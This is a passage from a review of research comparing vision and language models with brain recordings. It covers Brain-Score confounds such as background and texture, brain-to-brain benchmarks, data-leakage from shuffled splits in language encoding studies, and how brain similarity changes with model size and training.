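They fitted the regression with Brain-Score's code and tested it on 168 pairs of pictures. In the control condition, the network and the monkey saw the same picture. In the other condition, the network saw the same object from the same viewpoint but on a different background. Changing the background cut the score by more than half, though it should have made little difference if the score reflected object recognition alone. The researchers add that the remaining score may not reflect object recognition either, because the two pictures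 still shared the object's texture.

Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, reply that this is a misunderstanding of IT, which encodes much besides an object's category. An accurate model of IT should therefore respond to backgrounds too. *Human visual cortex and deep convolutional neural networks care deeply about object background* (2023) supports them. It compared four networks with electroencephalography (EEG) recordings of electrical activity at the scalp, taken while people categorised objects. Backgrounds strongly affected both the networks and the brain responses.

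The reply seems correct but incomplete. A second monkey's brain would also predict the first monkey's responses less well if the second monkey saw the wrong background, and the experiment did not include this comparison. But the experiment does show that the score does not measure object recognition alone, which matters because people often use Brain-Score as if it did.

### Texture in networks and in the brain

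Texture poses a harder version of the same problem. The cue-conflict test showed that people name objects mainly by shape, while many image classifiers rely heavily on texture. If those classifiers still predict brain activity well, texture may be the reason.

Loke, Soerensen and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Networks Are Predictive of Neural Data Through Textures*, recorded EEG from 57 people who saw 200 pictures in three versions: the original photograph, the object without its background, and a synthetic texture that kept the photograph's local patterns but contained no recognisable object. The researchers used five networks' dissimilarity tables to predict those computed from the EEG, and tested the predictions on pictures and people they had left out.

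When people looked at the original photographs, the networks' responses to those photographs predicted the EEG only marginally better than their responses to the textures did. The match was closest when both people and networks were shown the textures. Loke and colleagues conclude that the networks predict brain activity largely because they and the brain are both sensitive to texture.

Two features of the experiment call for some caution. Each picture appeared for only a tenth of a second in a rapid stream, which may favour quick responses to local patterns over slower processing of shape. An image classifier generated the textures, so they may preserve the kind of information that classifiers use.

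*Shared texture-like representations, not global form, underlie deep neural network alignment* (2026) argues for the same explanation. It notes that many researchers have taken successful predictions of brain activity as evidence that networks and brains recognise objects through shared computations, but that networks with more accurate recognition do not reliably predict brain activity better.

The main reply is that the visual brain also codes a good deal of texture. Jagadeesh and Gardner (2022), cited by Loke and colleagues, found texture-like representations of objects in human visual cortex, including areas that respond selectively to certain categories. *Texture bias in primate ventral visual cortex* also reports a bias toward texture in recordings from macaque IT, using unfamiliar objects whose shape, texture and pose varied independently. A network that predicts IT through texture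 may therefore be capturing a real property of IT.

This defends the claim that networks resemble IT, but it makes the claim less useful as evidence about recognition. People can name an object by its shape even when its texture is misleading, so the brain must use shape somewhere. Areas after IT may extract it, or they may draw on a part of IT's activity that contributes little to the average prediction score. Either way, a network could predict most of IT's measurable response and still lack the information people use to identify objects.

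A recent comparison complicates the texture explanation. If networks predict the brain through texture, we might also expect those with higher Brain-Scores to organise textures more as people do. de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026) tested this on 12 networks in *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, using 5,640 pictures that people had sorted into 47 classes with labels such as "striped" and "blotchy". For each picture, they measured how strongly each pair of features in a layer occurred together, regardless of where in the picture. They then grouped the pictures by these measurements and compared the groups with the human classes.

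The best grouping captured about 2.7 of a possible 5.5 bits of information about the human classes. Networks with higher Brain-Scores did no better, with nonsignificant correlations of −0.13 for the overall vision score and −0.10 for the IT score. But with only 12 networks, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.58 to reach significance, so a moderate relationship remains possible. The labels also reflect how people describe textures in words, which may have little to do with the texture signals in IT. The researchers suggest that human texture perception may depend on combining information from the wider context. That would fit the advantage de Paolis and colleagues found for vision transformers, which combine information this way.

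### Comparing models with a second brain

Several of these arguments depend on how well one brain would do in the network's place. Feather and colleagues propose making that comparison the standard test. A researcher picks a similarity measure and applies it to every pair of individuals, then to the model paired with each individual. The model passes if a statistical test cannot distinguish the two sets of results and the model is not systematically further from the brains than they are from one another. A model of the whole organism must also pass an equivalent test of behaviour.

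The brain-to-brain score, which measures how well one person's brain responses predict another's, is usually lower than a noise ceiling based on repeated viewings, because two people's brains differ even without noise. Suppose the noise ceiling is a correlation of 0.80, the brain-to-brain score is 0.50, and a model reaches 0.45. The model scores 56 percent of the noise ceiling but 90 percent of the brain-to-brain score.

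Feather and colleagues find that models reach about 90 percent of the brain-to-brain score on common benchmarks for macaque IT and for human fMRI responses to natural images. They conclude that the field needs harder benchmarks more than small improvements on these. Models still fall far short of the brain-to-brain score in some other areas, including part of the primate frontal cortex.

A model can also pass because there are too few animals, or the recordings are too noisy, for the test to detect a real difference. Noise also puts the second brain at a disadvantage, because its recordings vary from one viewing to the next while a network's activity usually does not. A network could therefore predict a person's brain activity better than another person's scan does without being more similar to it. Feather and colleagues recommend correcting the scores for noise, which should reduce this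 problem.

Höfling and colleagues applied the standard to 47 image and video models, using fMRI from ten people who watched more than 1,000 three-second clips. With regression, the best models matched or exceeded the brain-to-brain score in almost every visual region. These models had little in common and included V-JEPA 2, which learns from video without labels; CLIP; and a model trained to reconstruct the three-dimensional layout of scenes. Averaging the other nine people's scans to predict the tenth gave a considerably higher reference score, because averaging removes much of the noise.

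The models had more room for improvement on RSA. The leading version of V-JEPA 2 reached 57 percent of the brain-to-brain score in V1 and 86 percent in V6, an area in the upper visual pathway, but only 30 percent in a region that includes the fusiform face area.

### Patterns across brain regions

Since so many models had similar scores, Höfling and colleagues added a test based on how regions relate to one another. The features that visual areas respond to become more complex along the pathway, so V1 in one person should resemble V1 in another person closely, V4 less closely, and face-selective areas less still. A good model of V1 should show the same decline. In this (invented) example, two networks have the same score for V1:

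| Compared with another person's brain | V1 | V4 | Face area |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's V1 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Network A | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Network B | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

Network A's row has a correlation of almost 1 with the row for the person's V1, while network B's has one of −0.40. Network B may contain features that help predict V1, but it does not relate to the rest of the visual system as V1 does.

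The real test covered 19 regions, each with a distinctive pattern that was very similar from one person to the next. For six of them, including V1, V2 and V3, the pattern also resembled the strength of the region's physical connections to other regions, as estimated from brain scans of 1,065 people. This makes it less likely that the patterns are an accident of the video data.

No model reproduced the patterns as well as people reproduced one another's. The models with the highest ordinary scores were often not the best on this test, and the V-JEPA models did poorly for most regions. When Höfling and colleagues required a model to be close to the best on both tests, few qualified for most regions.

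A model that fails this test can still be useful. *Only Brains Align with Brains* distinguishes models that predict the brain from models that explain how it works, and accurate prediction may be enough for a "digital twin", a simulated brain that researchers can experiment on. The test is new, and the evidence comes from ten people watching one collection of short videos. Even so, the results show that models with nearly equal brain scores can relate to the visual system in quite different ways.

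## Predicting the language network of the brain from language models

Encoding models work for language much as they do for vision, with sentences in place of pictures. But while a vision experiment can show its pictures in any order, the sentences of a passage must appear in order, so each brain response comes just after the response to a related sentence. Some of the best-known results in this field depended on how researchers handled this.

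### Locating the language network in each person

The language network is a group of areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, mostly on the left, that respond strongly to both spoken and written language. Its exact position varies between people, so researchers find it with a separate task called a localizer, in which each person reads ordinary sentences and sequences of made-up words. Researchers mark out six broad zones in each hemisphere where the network usually lies. Within each zone, they keep the 10 percent of voxels whose response to sentences most clearly exceeds their response to made-up words. For patients with electrodes on the surface of the brain, they keep the electrodes that respond significantly more to sentences than to made-up words.

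### The founding studies

*The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021) compared 43 language models with three existing datasets. GPT-2 XL, the largest version of a model that OpenAI released in 2019, did best overall.

| Dataset | People | Material | Recording | Noise ceiling (correlation) | GPT-2 XL, share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages | 10 | 627 sentences in short passages, read | fMRI | 0.32 | Close to 100% |
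| Sentences | 5 | 52 eight-word sentences, read word by word | Electrodes | 0.17 | Close to 100% |
| Stories | 5 | 8 stories of about five minutes, heard | fMRI | 0.20 | 32% |

The ceilings are low, so a perfect score on the passages means a correlation of 0.32, which accounts for about 10 percent of the variation in the recordings.

The study was influential because it found that models better at predicting the next word of a text also had higher brain scores, with an average correlation of 0.44, while performance on other language tasks did not correlate with brain scores. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as evidence that the human language system is built around prediction. They also found that untrained models with random weights scored well above chance, and inferred that a model's architecture contributes a good deal to its resemblance to the brain.

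The 43 models differed in size, design and training text all at once, so it was hard to say which difference mattered. To address this, Caucheteux and King (2022), in *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing*, trained several dozen small models on the same Wikipedia text and tested each at 100 stages of training. They also used a much larger brain dataset, with fMRI and MEG recordings from 102 people who read 400 separate Dutch sentences. Brain scores again rose with accuracy at predicting words, with average correlations of 0.77 for MEG and 0.57 for fMRI.

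Even untrained models reached an average fMRI score of 0.019, about a third of the best score of 0.056. The fMRI score peaked in models that predicted 32 percent of words correctly, but the most accurate models, at 46 percent, scored significantly lower.

Neither study shows that the brain predicts words before they arrive. Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022), in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, tested for such prediction directly. Nine epilepsy patients with electrodes on the brain listened to a 30-minute podcast. A separate group of 50 people read the transcript and guessed each of its 5,113 words in turn. They were right 28 percent of the time on average, and the words that were easier for them to predict also tended to be easier for GPT-2 to predict (a correlation of 0.79).

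The patients' brain activity carried information about a word up to 800 milliseconds before its onset. When GPT-2 predicted the wrong word, activity before the onset matched the wrong prediction, and activity afterwards matched the word spoken. The response about 400 milliseconds after a word's onset was stronger when GPT-2 had assigned the word a lower probability.

Goldstein and colleagues also compared two ways of representing words. A static embedding such as GloVe gives a word the same list of numbers wherever it appears, so "shot" has the same representation in a bar and on a basketball court. GPT-2's representation changes with the preceding words. GloVe significantly predicted activity at 160 left-hemisphere electrodes, and GPT-2 did so at 208. To check that context was responsible for the difference, the researchers averaged GPT-2's representations of each word across all its occurrences,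 and the advantage disappeared.

### Shared prediction or useful features

Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, suggest that models that predict words well resemble the brain because they learn broadly useful features, rather than because both are predicting. Predicting the next word requires information about grammar, topic, word meaning and much else. A model that learns these features will be useful for almost any language task, including predicting activity in a brain that uses some of the same features for another purpose.

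They tested 97 representations taken from language models, translation systems, static embeddings and programs that label parts of speech. The brain data were fMRI recordings of five people who each listened to about five hours of stories. Next-word prediction correlated with brain scores at 0.847, replicating the earlier finding. They then measured how general each representation was by compressing the information it draws from the text into 20 numbers and testing how well those numbers predicted the other 96 representations. Generality correlated with brain scores at 0.864, which was not significantly different from the correlation for next-word prediction.

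The third measure was how well each representation predicted the internal activity of a system that translates English into German. It correlated with brain scores at 0.780, although none of the participants spoke fluent German. The first correlation therefore doesn't show that the brain is built for prediction, since the same reasoning would imply that it is built for translation into German.

Their other argument compares layers of GPT-2. Later layers are better at predicting the next word, so if the brain represents such predictions, the last layer should explain something that earlier layers miss. Using the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 12 layers, they fitted one encoding model with layer 9, one with layer 12, and one with both. Adding layer 12 to layer 9 did not explain significantly more variation anywhere in the cortex.

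This argument is less decisive than the one about German. The brain could learn language by predicting words without storing its predictions in a form that resembles a model's last layer. Antonello and Huth consider that version of the theory too vague to test. fMRI may also be too slow to detect brief predictions.

Electrodes do not have that problem, but the evidence from the podcast is open to the objection about features. The words before "monkeys" already provide a good deal of information about it, so brain activity that reflects only those words will also carry some information about the next one. This problem partly applies to the result for wrong guesses too, because GPT-2 calculates its guess from the same preceding words. Goldstein and colleagues showed that the effect survives when they account for the immediately preceding word, which weakens the objection but does not remove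 it. Antonello and Huth do not deny that the brain predicts, but they argue that encoding models have not shown it, and they seem to be right about the correlations across models.

### How shuffled splits leak the answer

A more basic problem is that the scores depend on which responses researchers hold out for testing. *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the three datasets from the 2021 study and found that this choice had produced several of that study's main results.

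The original analysis held out sentences at random, a method known as shuffled splits, so the second sentence of a passage could be in the test set while the first and third were in the training set. Contiguous splits instead hold out whole passages or stories.

The difference matters because brain recordings are autocorrelated: responses close together in time tend to be alike, partly for reasons unrelated to the words. Suppose a voxel's response stays around 3 throughout one passage and around −3 throughout another because the person was more alert during the first. If only the second sentence of each passage is held out, a model whose only input is which passage a sentence came from will predict both held-out responses almost correctly. If both passages are held out, the model can't do this because its training data include no responses from either one.

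Hadidi and colleagues built a model of this kind that contains no words. They gave each sentence its own dimension, with a 1 in that position and 0 everywhere else. They then blurred the numbers within each passage, so that the first three sentences might become (0.8, 0.2, 0), (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0, 0.2, 0.8). As a result, neighbouring sentences have similar representations, and the representations of sentences from different passages don't overlap.

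With shuffled splits, it predicted all three datasets about as well as GPT-2 XL or better, and GPT-2 XL was never significantly ahead. With contiguous splits, its score was necessarily zero. GPT-2 XL's scores also fell but stayed significantly above zero, so part of its success did not depend on shuffling.

Two models with equal scores might still explain different parts of the brain's response. To measure the overlap, the researchers fitted the simple model alone, the language model alone, and both together. If R² is the share of variation that a fit explains, the part of the language model's success that the simple model accounts for is

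Ω = 1 − (R²_both − R²_simple) / R²_language.

If the simple model explains 4 percent of the variation, the language model 5 percent and the two together 5.5 percent, then the language model adds 1.5 percentage points to the simple model. The simple model accounts for the other 3.5 of the language model's 5 points, so Ω is 70 percent. With shuffled splits, the model without words accounted for over 80 percent of what GPT-2 XL explained in the passages, over 50 percent in the sentences and nearly all of it in the stories.

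Some of what the wordless model captures is probably a response to language, because sentences in the same passage share a topic. This response cannot be separated from noise in these datasets, which is reason enough not to use shuffled splits with them.

### Which of the 2021 results survived

Shuffling affected some scores more than others, which can distort comparisons between models. In the passages, the first and last layers of GPT-2 XL scored highest with shuffled splits, while the middle layers scored highest with contiguous ones. Across the 48 layers, the two sets of scores correlated at between −0.60 and −0.86, depending on how the researchers combined the model's activity over the words of a sentence.

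Hadidi and colleagues then repeated the main comparisons with contiguous splits, ridge regression and 45 models, 36 of them from the original study. Models that use context still beat static embeddings on every dataset. But among these models, next-word prediction performance no longer correlated significantly with brain scores. The correlation was significant only when they included the static embeddings, which score poorly on both. Models that did well on one dataset no longer tended to do well on the others.

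The 2021 study had also found that GPT-2 and similar models, which process each word using only the text up to that point, were more brain-like than models such as BERT, which use the words on both sides. Part of this difference came from using each model's activity at the last token of a sentence, which in the passages is always the full stop. In GPT-2, only that position has access to the whole sentence. In BERT, every position does, so the model is less likely to concentrate the sentence's meaning at the full stop. With this method, 51 percent of the comparisons on the passages significantly favoured the GPT type, compared with fewer than 10 percent when the researchers averaged or summed activity over all the words.

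### Position and sentence length

An untrained GPT-2 has random weights and has learned no language, but its design encodes each word's position, and its summed activity grows with the number of words. Its representations therefore carry information about where a sentence falls in a passage and how long it is. Hadidi and colleagues built a second simple model from position and word rate, which is the number of words in each sentence or each two-second stretch of a story. With contiguous splits, this model accounted for more than 98 percent of what untrained GPT-2 XL explained in every dataset, and the untrained network added nothing significant in any voxel, electrode or region. On these data, the high scores of untrained models don't support the idea that the architecture itself is brain-like.

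Trained GPT-2 XL did only slightly better. For the passages, the researchers expanded the simple model with GloVe embeddings, which represent the meanings of individual words without their context.

| Dataset | Simple model, contiguous splits | Share of GPT-2 XL's success it accounts for | Where GPT-2 XL adds something significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages | Position, length and GloVe | Over 85% | 3.4% of voxels |
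| Sentences | Word position | Over 80% | 4.7% of electrodes |
| Stories | Position and word rate | Nearly 100% | No regions |

Three other language models, including one of Meta's Llama models, gave similar results.

These percentages are not a reliable measure of how much of the signal is an artefact. The original study of the 52 sentences found that activity at many electrodes rises from word to word as a person builds up the meaning of a sentence. Word position predicts this rise, but the rise may well be language processing. The figure for the stories is unstable because GPT-2 XL explained almost none of the signal there. With only a few hundred sentences, a regression on 1,600 units is also more likely to overfit than one on a handful of features, which puts the language model at a disadvantage.

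### How far the criticism reaches

The neuroscientist Samuel Nastase, one of Goldstein's co-authors, reviewed the preprint publicly. In *Open reviews* (2025), he calls the paper "unequivocally correct" about the methodological errors but worries that readers will take it as a verdict on the whole field. He lists more than a dozen studies that used contiguous splits or separate test stories, including those by Caucheteux and King, by Antonello and Huth, and by Goldstein and colleagues. Many fMRI studies since 2016 have also controlled for word rate.

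The published paper supports his view of how common the error is. Hadidi and colleagues identified eight studies with shuffled splits, nearly all of them based on the three datasets from 2021. Of 28 studies they reviewed that used other data, one used shuffled splits. The title also became more cautious, changing from *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains* in the preprint to a statement that spurious alignment "can emerge".

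Nastase also argues that the link with next-word prediction may have failed to appear because the three datasets are small and unusual. He cites two studies that do show the link, Caucheteux and King's with 102 participants and Antonello and Huth's with five hours of stories per person. However, Caucheteux and King compare networks ranging from untrained to fully trained, and Antonello and Huth include static embeddings and part-of-speech labellers, so both correlations partly reflect the difference between weak and strong representations. That kind of difference also produced a correlation in the reanalysis. Other studies with longer, more natural stories provide better evidence. Hadidi and colleagues say these studies often find the link across fully trained language models, and they describe the literature outside their three datasets as mixed but leaning positive.

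Nastase also questions the localizer, which selects voxels that respond strongly to sentences in general, whereas an encoding model can only predict differences between sentences. The localizer would select a voxel that responds at full strength to every sentence, but that voxel would leave the model only crude signals, such as length, to predict. He does not claim to know that this happened. Hadidi and colleagues reply that responses in these regions do vary reliably between sentences, but they accept that position and word rate might predict responses less well elsewhere in the brain.

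There is also some evidence that such crude signals do not explain everything. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) reports that correlations between language models and fMRI persist after dimensionality reduction and under a different similarity measure, and that they are specific to models trained on human language. Position alone is unlikely to explain this specificity, because a network trained on another kind of sequence would presumably track position too.

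### A test that no model passed

*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) reports the most negative result so far, with none of its 146 integrated comparisons meeting all of its conditions. The model must predict brain activity better than simple baselines and the best of a set of severe controls. Its pattern of similarity to different brain sites must resemble that of a real brain site. Removing a particular kind of information, such as how surprising a word is, must harm the predictions that match that information more than it harms others. The result must also come reasonably close to the agreement between brain recordings and hold across people and sessions.

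No comparison passed even the first test, on prediction, so relaxing the all-or-nothing rule would not have changed the count of zero. The rule is still strict. A model that deserved to pass, and had an 80 percent chance of meeting each of six independent conditions, would meet all six only about a quarter of the time.

The problem with that first test is that some of the severe controls contain real information about language. One keeps the words but scrambles their order, and another keeps the language model's activity but swaps the labels of its layers. Any similarity in how the brain and the model process individual words can therefore count against the model. Jia acknowledges that such controls can absorb language-related signal.

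The predictions were also very weak even before the severe controls were applied. Only 35 of 414 correlated positively with the brain data. That is surprising, since one of the three main datasets consists of electrode recordings from nine people listening to a podcast, apparently the same recordings in which Goldstein and colleagues found that GPT-2 predicted 208 electrodes. The analysis could detect simpler things, such as the onset of words, so the recordings contained some usable signal. But a difference in how the researchers processed the data is the likelier explanation for why this analysis found almost no prediction where the earlier one found a good deal.

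It is also unclear whether a human brain would pass. Jia used one brain recording in place of the model, but only for the similarity patterns and the comparison with the ceiling. Recordings from repeated sessions in one dataset passed on all nine measures, but comparisons between different people in the podcast data passed on none. Only an artificial signal planted in simulated data has met all the requirements. Under the standard that Feather and colleagues proposed for vision, failing a test does not count against a model if one person's brain also fails it when compared with another's.

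The models were also small, from DistilGPT-2 to a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, and 134 of the 146 comparisons came from a single MEG dataset. Still, the study is useful for showing how many results would look positive under looser rules. It found that 196 of the 414 predictions beat the simple baselines and more than half of the 2,304 similarity patterns had a positive raw score, so a positive score on one such measure is weak evidence.

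### What the remaining signal consists of

Language models predict something in the brain beyond position and length, at least in the larger datasets. One way to find out what it is is to change the sentences given to the model while keeping the brain data the same. If the prediction doesn't get worse, the brain score did not depend on what the change removed. Kauf, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) did this in *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity* and concluded that the match in the language network comes mainly from word meanings and much less from syntax. This fits Gauthier and Levy's earlier doubts about fMRI and syntax.

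However, they used the passages from the 2021 study and shuffled splits (they were the only ones of the eight to report the shuffling clearly). Hadidi and colleagues repeated the comparison with contiguous splits. To represent syntax, they generated 100 new sentences with the same structure as each original but different content words, and averaged GPT-2 XL's activity over them. Position and length accounted for over 80 percent of what this representation explained, and for about 55 percent of what GloVe explained. Adding GloVe improved the prediction significantly in 7.6 percent of voxels, and adding syntax did so in almost none. Word meaning still contributes more than syntax, but both overlap so much with position and length that this dataset is poorly suited to comparing them.

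For the podcast recordings, predictions became substantially worse when Goldstein and colleagues swapped GPT-2's representations between different occurrences of the same word, such as "monkey" in the fifth sentence and "monkey" in the fiftieth. This suggests that some of the signal depends on context, not only on individual word meanings. The effect of context could reflect the particular sense of a word, the structure of the sentence or earlier events in the story, and swapping occurrences cannot distinguish these possibilities.

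More recent studies look inside the models. *Shared functional specialization in transformer-based language models and the human brain* (Kumar, Sumers and colleagues, 2024) studied attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. In fMRI data from people listening to stories, different heads predicted activity in different regions of the language network.

*Back to the Feature* (2026) uses individual features of a language model to predict electrode recordings of brain activity in people listening to a story. A single unit in a language model usually responds to several unrelated things, so a list of the units that matter for each brain area is hard to interpret. In a first attempt, the results also looked much the same for all areas and times. The researchers therefore used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's activity as a much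 longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then predicted the recordings from these features with Lasso, a form of regression that sets most weights to exactly zero. The features useful for prediction differed between the superior temporal gyrus (in the temporal lobe) and the inferior frontal gyrus (in the frontal lobe), and between the periods before and after a word began.

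The features that Lasso selects for a brain area are better evidence than a single score, because researchers can inspect each feature and compare it with a suspected confound. But when two features carry nearly the same information, Lasso may keep one and drop the other more or less by accident, so it can select different features for two areas that respond to the same things.

Another approach is to study the brain responses that models predict badly. *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* used a language model to propose what the badly predicted parts of stories had in common. The two main themes were social and emotional understanding, and physical common sense. GPT-2 XL predicted the brain responses better after further training on material about these themes. The second theme fits the finding that text-only models capture less about the sensory and physical properties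 of things than about other properties. However, the texts in this study were all narratives, and GPT-2 XL is far weaker than current models on both themes.

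## How alignment with humans changes with model size and training

Much of the evidence on language comes from GPT-2, a 2019 model. How far this evidence applies to later models depends on how similarity to people changes as models get larger and train for longer. Some researchers compare many finished models, which usually differ in size, training data and tuning all at once. Others compare checkpoints, copies of one model saved at intervals during training, which differ only in how much training they have had.

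### Eight language models followed through training

In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) tested eight sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models all trained on the same 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The models ranged from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and the team tested them at 34 training checkpoints. They used the three brain datasets from the 2021 study by Schrimpf and colleagues, plus fMRI from five people reading 1,000 separate six-word sentences and five people listening to two stories.

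AlKhamissi and colleagues first tested the scoring methods by giving models random tokens while still using brain data from real sentences. A useful score should fall sharply in this test. Encoding-model scores did, while RSA scores separated random from real text less well. CKA scored random text about as high as real text, and it scored untrained models above trained ones. CKA's width bias probably explains much of this, since some datasets had only a few hundred sentences. The researchers used encoding models for their main results.

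On the passages dataset, holding out whole topics for testing instead of random sentences halved the trained models' scores and cut those of untrained models even more. Untrained models still scored about half as high as trained ones. Untrained networks that combined information from all the words in a sentence scored higher than those that used only the last word, and encoding each word's position also raised scores. AlKhamissi and colleagues take this as evidence that combining context makes an architecture more brain-like. The reanalysis by Hadidi and colleagues suggests a simpler explanation, that these networks mostly track position and sentence length.

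To compare models of different sizes fairly, the researchers selected the same number of units from each, using a localizer like the one used on people.

Brain scores stayed near the untrained level for the first 128 million tokens, climbed steeply until about 8 billion, and then levelled off for the remaining 97 percent of training. The curves looked much the same at every model size. SmolLM2-360M, a model from another family, showed a similar plateau over a much longer period, with an average score between 0.47 and 0.54 of the noise ceiling from 250 billion to 4 trillion tokens.

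The datasets behind that average differ widely. SmolLM2 had already reached the ceiling on the passages at the first of these checkpoints, so its score there had little room to rise. Its score on the two stories never rose above 0.05. On the six-word sentences, which had by far the most reliable brain data, the score rose unevenly from 0.47 to 0.63, so some improvement may continue after the average has levelled off.

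### Grammar, reasoning and size

AlKhamissi and colleagues also gave each checkpoint two tests of grammar and six of world knowledge and reasoning. A typical grammar item pairs a grammatical sentence with a nearly identical ungrammatical one, and the model passes if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Grammar scores rose early and then flattened, as brain scores did, while knowledge and reasoning scores kept improving. In a regression, grammar scores predicted brain scores significantly better than reasoning scores did. AlKhamissi and colleagues conclude that the language network mainly encodes the form of language and that reasoning depends on other parts of the brain.

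The timing fits this conclusion but does not establish it, because any two quantities that rise early and then flatten will correlate. Models presumably also learn the meanings of common words in this period, which neither group of tests measured separately, so the same curve could also fit Kauf and colleagues' finding that word meanings matter more than syntax. AlKhamissi and colleagues did not test the brain areas involved in reasoning, because the sentences in public datasets do not reliably engage them.

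With the number of units fixed, the average brain score of the fully trained models declined as model size increased from 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters. Taking more units from every model raised the scores slightly but barely changed the models' ranking.

### Why agreement with reading times falls

Readers tend to slow down at words they don't expect. Researchers compare this slowdown with a model's surprisal, which is −log₂ p for a word the model gave probability p. A word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with probability 1/64 has 6 bits. AlKhamissi and colleagues correlated Pythia's surprisal with the reading times of 180 people who read stories word by word at their own pace.

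Model surprisal and human reading times agreed well early in training, but agreement declined as the models became better than people at predicting the next word. A model trained on billions of words may easily predict a technical term or a rare name that makes most readers pause, so its surprisal is low where people slow down. In a related result from 2023, Oh and Schuler found that surprisal from larger models fits reading times less well.

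Brain scores rose along with next-word prediction and agreement with reading times only up to about 2 billion training tokens. After that, brain scores became less closely related to both measures, and in the larger models they became negatively correlated with agreement with reading times. This limits the earlier finding that models that predict the next word better have higher brain scores. It also shows that a model's measured alignment can depend on which human data it is compared with. Brain scores are based on a model's internal activity, while the surprisal values compared with reading times come from its output probabilities. Those probabilities can move away from human expectations while the internal activity continues to predict brain responses.

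### A study of 630 finished models

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment between Brains and AI*, found that models with better benchmark results were more similar to the brain. They used fMRI data from four people who had looked at thousands of photographs, then gave the same photographs to 594 vision models and a caption for each one to 36 language models. The correlation between benchmark results and brain similarity was 0.89 for language models, using a combined score for knowledge, reasoning and following instructions, and 0.53 for vision models, using ImageNet accuracy.

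| | AlKhamissi and colleagues | Shen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | Eight sizes of one family, at 34 checkpoints | 36 finished models from several families, 0.5 to 72 billion parameters |
| What people did | Read or listened to language | Looked at photographs |
| What models read | The same language | Captions for the photographs |
| Brain areas | Language network | The best-matching 5 percent of 180 regions across the cortex |
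| Measure | Encoding model | CKA |
| Units compared | Same number from each model | Whole layers, compressed if they had more than 4,096 units |

The two studies have similar findings about training. Shen and colleagues also followed Pythia checkpoints and found that overall brain similarity levelled off after about 10 percent of training, while benchmark results continued to improve. The studies' findings differ on whether more capable fully trained models are more brain-like.

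Size explains part of the correlation among finished models, since larger models tend to do better on benchmarks. In a conference poster, *Convergent Evolution across Modalities, Scales and Training Trajectories*, Shen and colleagues report that controlling for parameter count reduces the correlations to 0.54 for language and 0.31 for vision. They conclude that capability matters, rather than parameter count. The remaining correlations support a role for capability, but the drop suggests that size accounted for a good deal of the original correlations.

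The width bias in CKA may also favour larger models, though probably less than it would in AlKhamissi and colleagues' data. Each person contributed nearly 25,000 responses, which makes chance similarity much lower than with a few hundred sentences. Shen and colleagues found that nearest-neighbour measures, whose chance level does not depend on width, ranked similarities in much the same order.

Their version of CKA raises another problem. Instead of inner products, it uses a similarity that falls off with distance:

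K(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²),

where x and y are a system's responses to two inputs, and the researchers set σ to fixed values between 20 and 100. Linear CKA ignores the overall scale of the activity, but this version does not. With σ = 20, two inputs at a distance of 20 have a similarity of 0.61. If every activity value doubles, the distance becomes 40 and the similarity drops to 0.14, although the arrangement of the inputs is the same. Unless all the models are first put on a common scale, some may score higher just because their activity values are larger or smaller.

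The alignment patterns were also nearly identical across the four people, with correlations of at least 0.997 for language models. Shen and colleagues take this as evidence of universal principles of computation, but a bias that depended only on the model would produce the same agreement.

Both main results could still be correct, because they concern different parts of the brain. The later conference abstract of *Alignment between Brains and AI* acknowledges that the language result reflects "visual-semantic alignment", since the brain responses were to images. The language models matched limbic and default-mode regions best, which Shen and colleagues associate with abstract concepts and integrating meaning. A more capable model might represent the scene in a caption better, and so match these regions better, without becoming more similar to the language network. Scoring one set of models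 with both procedures would show how much of the disagreement comes from the method.

Shen and colleagues also suggest that brain-like representations may help models become more capable, because brain similarity rises before benchmark results do. They used Granger tests, which measure whether the history of one quantity improves forecasts of another beyond what the second quantity's own history provides. Past brain similarity helped predict later performance in 9 of 10 tests, while past performance helped predict later brain similarity in 3 of 10. This is weak evidence of cause, because most things that a model learns early, such as which words tend to occur together, would probably also help forecast its later benchmark results.

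### Larger models or just more features

Before these two studies, the best-known result on size in language models favoured larger ones. Antonello and colleagues (2023) found in *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI* that predictions of brain activity in three people improved with the logarithm of model size. The gain from 125 million to 30 billion parameters was about 15 percent, or about 2 percent per doubling. In some areas, such as the higher auditory cortex, the predictions were already close to the noise ceiling.

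Larger models usually have wider layers, which give the regression more features even if the model has learned nothing more about language. In *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data*, Lin, Zhu and Schuler (2025) controlled for this by comparing each trained model with an untrained one of the same design and width, up to 66 billion parameters, and measuring only what the trained model added. By this measure, larger models predicted both reading times and fMRI data less well than smaller ones.

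This control may be too strict. An untrained model still responds differently to different words, so a wide one may capture much of the brain's response to individual words, leaving less for the trained model to add. AlKhamissi and colleagues instead controlled for width by fixing the number of units, and they also found no benefit from size. Together, these results make it likely that extra features account for part of the 15 percent gain, but probably not all of it, because Antonello and colleagues found that wider layers could lower the score when the model did not also perform better.

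*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 fMRI studies and concluded that alignment tends to increase with scale and performance, though neither fully explains it. It cites a study by Hosseini and colleagues in which models trained on only 100 million words reached nearly the maximum brain score. That result is hard to reconcile with Pythia, whose scores had barely changed after 128 million tokens. One possible reason for the difference is that a model can train on a small collection of text many times and so learn more from each word.

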